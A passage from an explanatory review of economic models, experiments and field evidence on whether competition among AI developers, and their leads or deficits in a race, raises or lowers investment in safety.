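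Now suppose customers notice safety, so that an hour of safety work does half as much to win sales as an hour of work on the product. The firm starts with more safety work, about 28 hours, but competition still cuts it to 20, because winning is now worth more and an hour on the product still does more to win. Competition stops reducing safety work only when that work wins sales at least as effectively as anything else the firm could do.

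The result changes if the firm can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage. Safety work then no longer takes hours away from the product, and a bigger prize leads the firm to spend more on both. Much therefore depends on whether a developer is short of money or time. It can raise more money, and may well do so when a rival is close, but if it is short of time before a release, it has less room to increase testing and speed together.

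Firms also invest in safety to protect their reputation, and intense competition weakens this incentive by reducing the future profit that a good reputation brings. Suppose careful production costs a firm 3 points a year more than careless production. Customers can't see the difference, but a careless firm has a 25% chance each year of an accident that drives them all away. If the firm earns 10 points a year and expects five more years of business, its reputation is worth 50 points. Being careless for a year would save the firm 3 points but lose it 12.5 on average, so it is careful. If competition cuts its profit to 2 points a year, its reputation is worth only 10 points and the average loss falls to 2.5. That is less than the 3 points it would save, so the firm is careless.

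Legal liability can close this gap. If the careless firm also has to pay 4 points in damages after an accident, its average loss rises from 2.5 to 3.5 and it becomes careful again. The liability needed to make a firm careful depends on how much profit competition has left it to lose, which is one reason to consider competition and liability together. *Competition, product safety, and product liability* (Chen and Hua, 2017) does this.

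The same fall in profit can therefore encourage level rivals to do more research, because it increases the reward for pulling ahead. It can also discourage them from taking precautions that customers can't see, because it makes their existing customers less valuable.

### Safety investment in an AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) includes safety directly in a model of competition. One provider sells access to a large language model, and several companies build competing products with it. Travel agencies, for example, might use it in a chatbot that answers customers' questions but sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents lead to fines and damage the companies' reputations. Both the provider and the companies can pay for more safety training to reduce accidents.

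If S is the total amount of safety training behind a company's product, accidents add b/S^β to its costs for each unit it sells. Here b measures how expensive accidents are for the company, and β how quickly training reduces them. The company adds training until

S = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the cost of training and A measures how much the company's profit rises when its unit costs fall. If the provider has already supplied more than this amount, the company adds none.

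A company with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its rivals. Because each company ignores its rivals' lost sales, competing companies invest more in safety than would maximise the profit of the whole industry. With two companies, very similar products (a similarity of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each chooses 35% more safety than would maximise their joint profit. Dafoe's argument that rivals spend too much on winning still holds in this market, but here that spending includes safety, because being safer helps a company win business.

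More competition can also reduce safety. In the same example, each company chooses about 7% less safety than it would if the two sold in separate markets, because competition makes each company sell less per customer, so preventing accidents saves it less money. Going from two companies to five, with a similarity of 0.5, reduces each one's target by another 17%. Tsoy finds that making products more similar first lowers the companies' safety target and then raises it, while adding companies always lowers it.

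The provider's safety training helps every company that uses the model, but the provider has to bargain for its share of the benefit. Suppose it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, its training transfers only partly to the companies' own tasks (ρ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation), and the companies add some safety training of their own. The provider then chooses only a quarter of the safety training that would maximise industry profit. The companies make up the difference, so their products end up just as safe, but the industry spends more than it needs to. If the companies add no training, the provider alone determines how safe the products are, and customers get less safe products when it trains too little.

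The AI developers in this race are mostly providers in Tsoy's model, but its main result concerns competition among their business customers. Tsoy also sketches an extension with several providers, in which competition lowers the fees they can charge but leaves investment in safety unchanged. The model therefore gives no reason to expect AI developers to become safer as the gap between them shrinks, though it shows how competing customers might demand safer systems from them.

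Liability has a limited effect on the provider too. If a regulator moves some of the companies' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and nobody's investment changes. Making the provider pay for harm that nobody paid for before increases safety investment if training can prevent most of that harm. If it can't, investment may fall because the extra cost makes the whole business less profitable.

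These results are more favourable to safety than those of the racing models because this model assumes that safety training never makes the system less useful and that nobody loses sales by taking time over it. It also covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training, not catastrophic risks. Those assumptions may suit a travel agency's chatbot, but they remove the conflict between safety and speed that a close race creates.

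### When being safer is a way to escape

Competition rewards safety only if buyers can see it, as Askell and colleagues noted, and some faults are much easier to see than others. A travel agency can test a chatbot on its own customers' questions and compare it with a rival's. It is much less likely to discover a fault that appears once in 10 million conversations, so a developer that spends a month removing such a fault gains little advantage over its rivals. Car buyers can use crash ratings to compare how cars perform in a rare event.

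Buyers must also want the kind of safety on offer. Most businesses would pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers. But Tsoy also counts refusing to help with misconduct as a form of safety, and customers who want that help would prefer a system that refuses less often. Honest customers may also dislike a cautious system if it turns down legitimate requests. Close competition for these customers gives developers a reason to weaken the safeguard, even when everyone can see how strong it is.

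Finally, the harm must fall on the buyer, or the seller must suffer for it through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. In Tsoy's formula with β = 1, a company that pays for only a quarter of the damage from its accidents chooses half as much safety as one that pays for all of it. A company that pays for none has no reason to add any safety training.

When all these conditions hold, a small gap can make developers safer, the opposite of the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Suppose every buyer values a month's lead in capability at 10 points and a visibly safer system at 8. A developer one month behind can't win customers by being safer, so the leader can keep them without investing in safety. If the gap shrinks to half a month, the lead is worth only 5 points. The laggard can then take the whole market by being safer, so the leader has to match its safety. The leader faces this pressure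 whenever its lead is shorter than about 24 days. If buyers value safety at only 2 points because most of the harm falls on other people, the leader faces it only when the lead is shorter than about six days.

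## Models of AI companies choosing how fast to develop and when to release

Even if customers don't reward safety, a disaster would hurt the company that caused it, so the company has some reason to slow down. Several models from 2026 are about whether that reason still holds when a rival may not slow down too. In some, companies divide their resources between speed and safety, and in others they choose a release date or a pace of development.

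### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each company splits limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first, while safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. As more companies enter, each puts a larger share into speed. In the model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies therefore brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous.

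When more than a critical number of companies compete, AGI becomes so dangerous that a company expects to be worse off for building it, yet the race continues. For example, suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. A safe system gives its builder 100 points, and a disaster takes 150 from every company, whoever caused it. Building AGI then yields −25 points on average, while letting a rival build it yields −75. Every company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, each would rather build it first. Each company considers only its own loss from a disaster, not the losses of its rivals or the public.

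Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer companies than the critical number, but more dangerous when there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few companies. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

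Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a company can sometimes slow its rivals by convincingly committing to caution. A cautious public project can have the same effect. Companies may even ask for regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds every developer would free each of them from the pressure to keep up. Like Gan's result on adding companies, these findings concern the number of rivals rather than the gap between them.

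Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a disaster has no effect on the decision to race. In the model, either of two players can deploy AGI first. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, p the chance that it is safe, and D the loss a disaster would cause each player. If the first to deploy gets all of the value, that player expects pV − (1 − p)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − p)D. Both payoffs include the same expected disaster loss, so deploying first is better whenever pV is greater than I, however large D is.

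With p = 50%, I = 10 and D = 100, each player wants to be first once V exceeds 20, but neither can expect a profit until V exceeds 120. Doubling the cost of a disaster raises the profit threshold to 220 and leaves the threshold for wanting to be first at 20. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". The problem is worse when a player believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, it will want to deploy first at any positive V, because doing so appears to make a disaster less likely.

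Tan's argument depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys with the same chance of disaster. If waiting meant that nobody deployed for a year, the disaster term would no longer cancel, and a larger D would make waiting more attractive. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reaches the opposite conclusion. In that model, two players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins, and restraint is stable once the cost of a disaster exceeds the first-mover advantage. Tan replies that this choice is no longer available once the rival is racing.

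Tan suggests two remedies, sharing the prize and making the deployer liable. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 45% of the value of AGI for the players to wait until deployment benefited them jointly. Alternatively, the deployer would have to face a liability of 200 points for an unsafe system, twice one player's loss from a disaster. Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover a global catastrophe, but a smaller one would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

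### Releasing now or testing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two identical companies that have each built an AI system and can either release it immediately or test it for one period and then decide. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, and a company withdraws an unsafe one after the first period. A company that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when its rival joins. A company that releases an unsafe system pays a fixed liability and ignores any harm beyond that amount.

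Suppose a safe system earns 100 points a period for a company that has the market to itself, and companies that release together split the market evenly. Each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, which would cost a lone seller 1,000 points. Releasing early therefore loses 10 points on average in the first period. Testing finds every fault, and the two systems' risks are partly correlated (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). Each company's expected profit over both periods is then:

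| Share kept by the first to release | Both test | Releases while rival tests | Tests while rival releases | Both release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 54 | 30 | 42 | Both release |
| 60% | 47 | 46 | 39 | 42 | Both test, or both release |
| 55% | 47 | 42 | 43 | 42 | Both test |

When the first company keeps 70% of the market, releasing early is better for each company whatever its rival does. Both end up with 42 points instead of 47, which is a race to the bottom. When the first company keeps 60%, a company prefers to test if it expects its rival to test, and to release if it expects its rival to release. Choi and his co-authors attribute a race driven by such expectations to the fear of missing out. It can start when a company believes its rival is about to release, even if technology and profits haven't changed.

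The general condition compares the gain from being first with the expected first-period loss from releasing early. The gain equals the chance that both systems are safe multiplied by the extra market share. If the gain is larger than the loss, both companies release. If the gain is between half the loss and the whole loss, fear of missing out can start a race, because companies that release together share the loss.

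Similar technology makes a race more likely because both companies' systems are then more likely to be safe, which leaves the companies to share the market. This matters for AI because many products use the same few underlying models. In the example, the effect is small. A race to the bottom requires the first company to keep about 62.3% of the market if the systems' faults are unrelated, and 61.1% if they are identical.

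When tests are less reliable, companies can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, so releasing one reveals whether the other is safe. Testing finds a fault only 75% of the time, the liability is 1,400 points, and the first company keeps 60% of the market. If both release, each expects 20 points, and if both test, each expects 14. If only one releases, it expects 4, while its rival learns from that release whether its own system is safe and expects 36. Each company therefore tests and waits for the other to release, even though both would expect more if they both released.

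This waiting costs the companies money, but it may be good for everyone else. If customers gain as much from a safe system as its maker would earn as the only seller, early release benefits society in this example only if an unsafe system does less than 3,200 points of harm. Choi and colleagues find that when the potential harm is large enough and both periods count equally, society does best if neither company releases early.

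They also find that as systems become more likely to be unsafe, the main problem shifts from racing to waiting. At still higher risk, neither company releases early, whether or not they coordinate. Danger discourages racing here, unlike in Tan's model, because each company bears the loss from its own unsafe system and can avoid that loss by not releasing it.

A regulator can correct part of the problem through liability. If a company receives a third of the benefit of a safe system, it should pay for a third of the harm from an unsafe one. The two companies' joint interest then matches society's, but each may still release early to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging more varied technology and weakening the first-mover advantage, for example by supporting AI models that anyone can download. They see a case for regulating releases directly if those measures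 are not enough. The companies in their model choose only when to release a system and can't spend more to make it safer.

### Three level labs and a common rule

Gan's model of prizes and shared hazard covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each devote a fixed 5% of their computing power to safety research and choose how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. Faster development gives safety researchers less time to learn how to control later, more capable systems.

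When the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would extend it to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. However, the racing figures are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan also assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, then sets competition just strong enough for them to choose that amount. The calculation therefore shows how much competition would be needed to explain such a race, but not that real labs would race this fast.

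Arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of a lab's expected payoff, of which 0.25% comes from being paid sooner and 2.5% from a better chance of winning the main commercial prize. The lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, so it accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule for every lab, all the danger counts and no lab's chance of winning changes, so a reduction of 0.25 points is enough to justify the same delay.

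To separate the contest from the externality, Gan removes one at a time:

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race but count all the danger they add | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs get no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the prize for speed is removed first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference between racing and a common rule. If the labs first count all the danger they add, the risk falls to 33%, and the further drop to 6% from removing the prize is 39% of the difference. The two shares average 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

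The split also depends on the chance that a race causes a catastrophe. If that chance is 25%, the contest explains 69% of the difference when Gan removes it first and 20% when Gan removes it second, or 44% on average. If the chance is below about 12%, the externality and impatience would be enough to explain the race, because the labs would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a prize for speed. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5 to 10% in surveys that Gan cites, although those estimates do not assume such a rapid race.

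In this model, a lead gives a lab only a moderate advantage. A lab a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are tied. If a lead mattered half as much, the labs would take about 29 months and the risk would fall to 49%.

All three labs are level in Gan's results, but the formula for the prize shows how a gap would change their incentives. If one lab were a year ahead, it would gain about 16% less from another month's lead, as a proportion of its expected payoff, than if all three were level, and each of its rivals would gain about 6% less. Close competition therefore modestly increases the pressure to get ahead. The number of labs matters more, since the risk is 53% with two labs and 81% with four.

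One lab's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. The rivals' response is weaker than the work of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors might suggest. Gan finds that rivals may even speed up in response to small changes if the prize for winning is small compared with the value a lab keeps whether or not it wins.

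Requiring more safety research also has a limited effect while labs remain free to race. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the extra computing power from customers. The risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan therefore expects the race to continue at the same speed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety audits but not speed.

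Complete openness would slow the labs as much as a common rule would. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none of the three could get ahead. Openness would also remove the externality, which arises because a lab doing separate research gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the danger. When research is shared, a lab's work brings every lab's arrival forward by a third as much and adds a third as much danger, so the lab weighs benefit and danger in the same proportion as the industry would.

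That result requires more openness than companies are likely to offer. A lab that delayed publication would gain a temporary lead, and any research that labs kept private would restore some of the incentive to race. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals could use what the labs published.

### When a leader has reason to slow down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms respond to each other and can change speed at any time, from a complete stop to a fixed maximum. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, and a disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm's system is ahead of what that research can handle. A disaster ends both firms' profits, but each firm cares only about its own lost profit, not about its rival's or about harm to the public.

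Suppose a firm's profit grows at 30% a year when it develops at full speed and shrinks at 20% a year when its rival does. If both race, profits grow at 10% a year. Safety research advances at half of full speed, so if both firms keep pace with it, their profits grow at 5% a year without any danger. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety research the leading firm goes. There are then three possibilities:

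- If the risk is below 5% a year, the extra growth from racing is worth more than the danger. A permanent safe pace cannot last, because either firm would do better by racing.
- If the risk is between 5% and 15% a year, the firms may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If the risk is above 15% a year, permanent racing cannot last. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, since the danger it avoids is worth more than the 15% growth it gives up.

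Faster safety research lowers both limits because outpacing that research brings less extra growth. If safety research advanced at 80% of full speed, the limits would be 2% and 6%.

Both firms prefer the safe pace in the middle range, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader considers slowing down until its rival catches up. Slowing down earns the leader about 1.5% less than racing if it expects the rival to race forever, but is worthwhile if it expects the rival to slow down after catching up.

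The gap between the firms matters because the danger depends only on the more advanced one. A leader can remove the danger by slowing down on its own, until its rival catches up. When the firms are level, slowing down achieves nothing unless both do it. But if safety research is far behind, even a firm with a lead keeps racing, because waiting for the research would mean giving up too much growth.

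Restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide their progress. If each firm sees its rival's system only on release, after a fixed delay, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. It keeps that lead even if both race afterwards. In the example with safety research at half of full speed, suppose the risk is 6% a year and firms discount future profits at 12% a year. The safe pace can then last only if the delay is at most about 17 months. If the risk is 5.5%, the limit is between eight and nine months. If the risk is above 15%, the safe pace can last however long the delay.

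Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside AI companies could reveal progress before release. In their model, the threat of a renewed race keeps both firms to the safe pace. Openness sometimes raises the risk in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, but there each side chooses only once, so it can't use what it sees to punish a rival for speeding up. Openness about capabilities is therefore more useful when companies can respond to what they learn.

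### Which assumptions lead to a race

The most pessimistic results assume that a company can't reduce the danger by holding back. Tan's player faces the same disaster whether it deploys or waits, so the severity of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. Fudenberg and Koh also assume a disaster that hurts both firms equally, but the leading firm in their model can prevent it for a time by slowing down, and the firms don't race permanently if the danger is great enough. The main question is therefore whether a real company's restraint would lower the total risk or only let a rival create the same risk a little later. The answer depends on how far behind the rival is and whether it would be any safer.

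A race also needs a large reward for being first. In the example based on Choi and colleagues' model, reducing the first company's market share from 70% to 55% is enough to make both companies test. In Gan's model, labs slow down sharply when speed no longer helps them win the prize, and in Tan's, players stop racing when they share the prize equally. None of these models shows how large the reward is in practice, and Askell and colleagues thought it might be small in AI.

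Another assumption is that safety can't help a company win. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors make speed and safety compete for the same resources, while Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety. Neither model includes customers who prefer a safer system, so neither can produce a race in which close rivals compete on safety.

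## Experiments on risk-taking ahead and behind in a race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the trailing team is willing to take more risk than the leader. Experiments can test whether people behave this way. In the innovation experiments by Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, people competed from level and unlevel positions but could not choose to be careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) added that choice.

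### A race with safe and unsafe steps

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them. Each participant ran a company in a technology race. In every round, each chose Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average length was nine rounds. Participants could see each other's past choices and progress.

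The company with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

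Over nine rounds, a player's expected earnings in points would be:

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Safe once, then Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

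A single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that never makes one. At the two higher risk levels, both players would do much better if neither ever chose Unsafe, but each can gain a lot by choosing it once. The last row shows that when the maximum risk is 90%, a player facing a reckless rival earns more by staying half a step behind than by drawing level, because under the rules losers can't suffer a setback.

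### The planned tests failed

The game comes from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which developers tend to copy whatever strategy has earned others the most. In a short race, if the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development, everyone does better when all develop safely. But safe behaviour spreads only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, so the model predicts mostly unsafe development at a risk of 60% and mostly safe development at 90%.

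Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions, and neither held. The first was that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but participants chose it 56% of the time at both levels. The second was that people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe.

The researchers added the 10% level later, and participants there chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is only just significant in a direct comparison, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The groups also differed widely in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of participants at the 10% level, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%.

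### A rival's last move and the size of the lead

After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Their findings about race position are therefore exploratory, and a new experiment would have to confirm them. Their regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward.

The clearest pattern is imitation. Players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe in the next round if a rival had chosen Unsafe in the round just played (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). An effect of that size would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 65%.

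The evidence that a lead makes people choose more safely is weaker. The coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), which would lower a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. If the regression leaves out each participant's first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

This effect also applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. An interaction of 0.466 (p = 0.011) reverses its direction for a player who has just chosen Unsafe. Adding up the relevant coefficients gives:

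| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Effect of one step of lead | What a 50% chance of Unsafe becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

The published coefficients don't show whether the two positive sums differ from zero. In simpler regressions that assume a lead has the same effect in every situation, the coefficient on the lead is 0.065 with the first-round choice included and 0.106 without it, and neither is significant at the 5% level. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence. Its regressions suggest that a lead makes people more careful when both sides are being careful, but not in general.

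The true effect of a lead could still be larger than these figures suggest. Choosing Unsafe often helps people get ahead, so many leaders are habitual risk-takers, which can hide any caution that a lead produces. However, Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race. In that analysis, the effect of a rival's Unsafe move falls to 0.282, and neither that effect nor the effect of a lead (−0.286) is significant at the 5% level.

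The regressions also assume that each extra step of lead has the same effect, whether it turns a deficit into a tie or a small lead into a large one, so they can't show whether people take the most risk when they are tied. That is the main question about close competition.

### What the experiment leaves out

A setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so the experiment is a useful test of Dafoe's claim that racing can damage safety even when rivals bear all of their own risk. When the maximum risk was 90%, participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, although two players who always did so could expect 7 points each instead of 59. But every participant had a rival and the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much safer people would have been without a race.

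In Han and colleagues' model, the results stay the same when the players share the damage from setbacks. But the model simulates developers who copy successful strategies, so this finding doesn't show how real people would act if their choices could hurt somebody else.

Safety also doesn't attract customers in this game, and there are no regulators or lawsuits, so a company can't get ahead by being safer.

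The rule that only winners can suffer a setback matters most for the findings about players who are behind. A player with no hope of catching up risks nothing by choosing Unsafe and earns an extra 1.4 points each time. Players who are behind may therefore choose Unsafe more often because they fear losing or because losers face no danger. A real company in second place, however, can still face lawsuits and lose customers if its product fails.

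### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same two-player race with AI language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds. They also trained a statistical program to predict each group's next move from five facts about the race, and measured how much it relied on each fact. These are the results for people and five of the models:

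| Player | Unsafe choices | Reliance on rival's last move | Reliance on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on its rival's previous move. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival much as people did, but was far more cautious overall. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time, and its choices depended almost entirely on the maximum risk. It nearly always chose Unsafe when that risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people behaved much the same at every level.

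People also varied more than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play, and people produced all 11. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races, and two patterns covered all of Claude Opus 5's. A group of copies of one model would therefore be a poor substitute for a group of people.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. This fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human data, that frequent Unsafe moves put a player in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe at almost the same rate in either position, 84% when leading and 87% when last.

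The instructions affected choices much more than position in the race did. Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race after a move. A model that fails to track who is ahead can't respond sensibly to a lead. These results are better evidence of how particular models respond to particular instructions than of how a company would behave.

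### Why a contestant who is behind may gamble

Economists have a separate explanation for why laggards take risks, based on how much results vary rather than how much harm they cause. Suppose one round remains and a developer is 2 points behind. A cautious project is equally likely to widen or narrow the gap by 1 point, and a bold one by 3 points. Only the bold project can win, and it does so half the time. A developer 2 points ahead has the opposite incentive, because the cautious project guarantees victory and the bold one puts it at risk.

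Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, extend this reasoning to a race that continues indefinitely. Each player's profit depends on how far ahead or behind it is. The players can't change how fast the gap moves on average, only how much its movement varies. Players who care enough about future profits play it safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

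Under some conditions, both players also gamble when neither is far ahead. Suppose the leader earns 10 points, the player behind earns nothing, and tied players earn 2 each. A gamble that breaks the tie at random gives each player 5 points on average, so both prefer it to staying tied. If tied players earned 6 points each, both would prefer to stay tied. Low profits for tied firms also drive the escape-competition effect, so intense competition may encourage close rivals to take bigger gambles as well as invest more.

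A laggard may even choose a worse method because it differs from the leader's. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, a laggard that follows the leader's path tends to succeed and fail when the leader does, so it rarely catches up. Suppose the laggard can overtake only if it succeeds and the leader fails. If both use a method that works 60% of the time and their results always match, the laggard never overtakes. If it switches to a method that works only 30% of the time but whose results are independent of the leader's, it overtakes in 12% of cases.

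A developer that is behind can gamble without becoming less safe. For example, it might bet on an unusual training method that is no more dangerous than the leader's. The theory predicts less safety only when the gamble itself is dangerous, such as releasing a system without testing it. The theory also doesn't fit the race experiment very well. In that experiment, an Unsafe move always adds 1.5 steps, which makes a player's progress faster rather than more variable, so a leader benefits from it too.

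### Weightlifters choosing how much to attempt

Weightlifting shows this kind of gamble more clearly, because lifters announce a weight before each of their six attempts. A heavier weight is worth more but harder to lift, so the announced weight shows how much risk a lifter chose, whether or not the lift succeeds. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

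The study compared each weightlifter's choices at different points in the same competition. Lifters took more risk as they fell from first place to sixth, where they attempted about 1.8 kg more than when leading, or half the usual increase between attempts. Below sixth place, risk-taking declined, and lifters below about 17th took no more risk than the leader. Lower-ranked lifters are less likely to catch up, so taking a risk is less worthwhile for them.

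The differences between neighbouring places were largest where one place matters most. The largest was between first and second, followed by the one between third and fourth, where the lifter in fourth misses a medal.

The pattern is clear, but the extra risk is small. Each additional kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so a lifter in sixth place accepts a chance of failure roughly 2 percentage points higher than the leader's.

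### Small leads, large leads and deficits

The evidence conflicts on how a small lead affects risk-taking. Genakos and Pagliero found that lifters with a close follower and a distant rival ahead attempted weights 1.2 kg lighter than those with close rivals on both sides, apparently to defend their position. But Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, found that bench-press competitors chose heavier weights both when a rival below threatened to pass them and when they could overtake someone above. These were mostly amateurs with no prize money at stake. Crowding also increased risk-taking among the professional weightlifters, who attempted heavier weights when over half of their competitors were within 10 kg of them.

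In theory, a small lead could make a competitor take more risk or less. *Overconfidence and risk taking* (2025) predicts that players who believe they have a modest advantage in ability will choose a high-risk strategy, while those who believe they have a large advantage will choose a low-risk one. A developer that thinks it is slightly better than its rivals may therefore be less cautious than one that thinks it is far better, even if both are wrong about their advantage.

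There is much less evidence about large leads. In the weightlifting data, competitors were far from the rivals on both sides in only 1% of cases, and these competitors took about as much risk as those with close rivals. In the AI race, a player needs two more Unsafe moves than its rival to gain one step, so large leads build slowly. The idea that a comfortable lead makes a developer careful therefore rests mainly on theory.

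The weightlifting results suggest that contestants take the most risk when they are behind but still have a realistic chance of catching up. This resembles Stafford and colleagues' model, where a weak laggard holds back but a stronger one may gamble. The AI race can't show whether people become more careful once they have no hope of catching up, because its rules don't penalize losers for Unsafe moves. However, *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments*, a study of professional teams, finds no support for the prediction that those behind will take more risk in the final stage.

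Pressure can also make people fail more often when they take the same risks. Genakos and Pagliero found that lifters in sixth place were at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than lifters in first place who had announced the same weight. They think psychological pressure is the most likely reason, which also fits their finding that lifters did worse at the most prestigious competitions. Nishihata and Otani found that bench-press competitors were less likely to succeed when trying to overtake someone. If AI developers respond to pressure similarly, a close race could lead to more mistakes even when nobody decides to cut corners.

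## Drug trials and protein structures under rivalry

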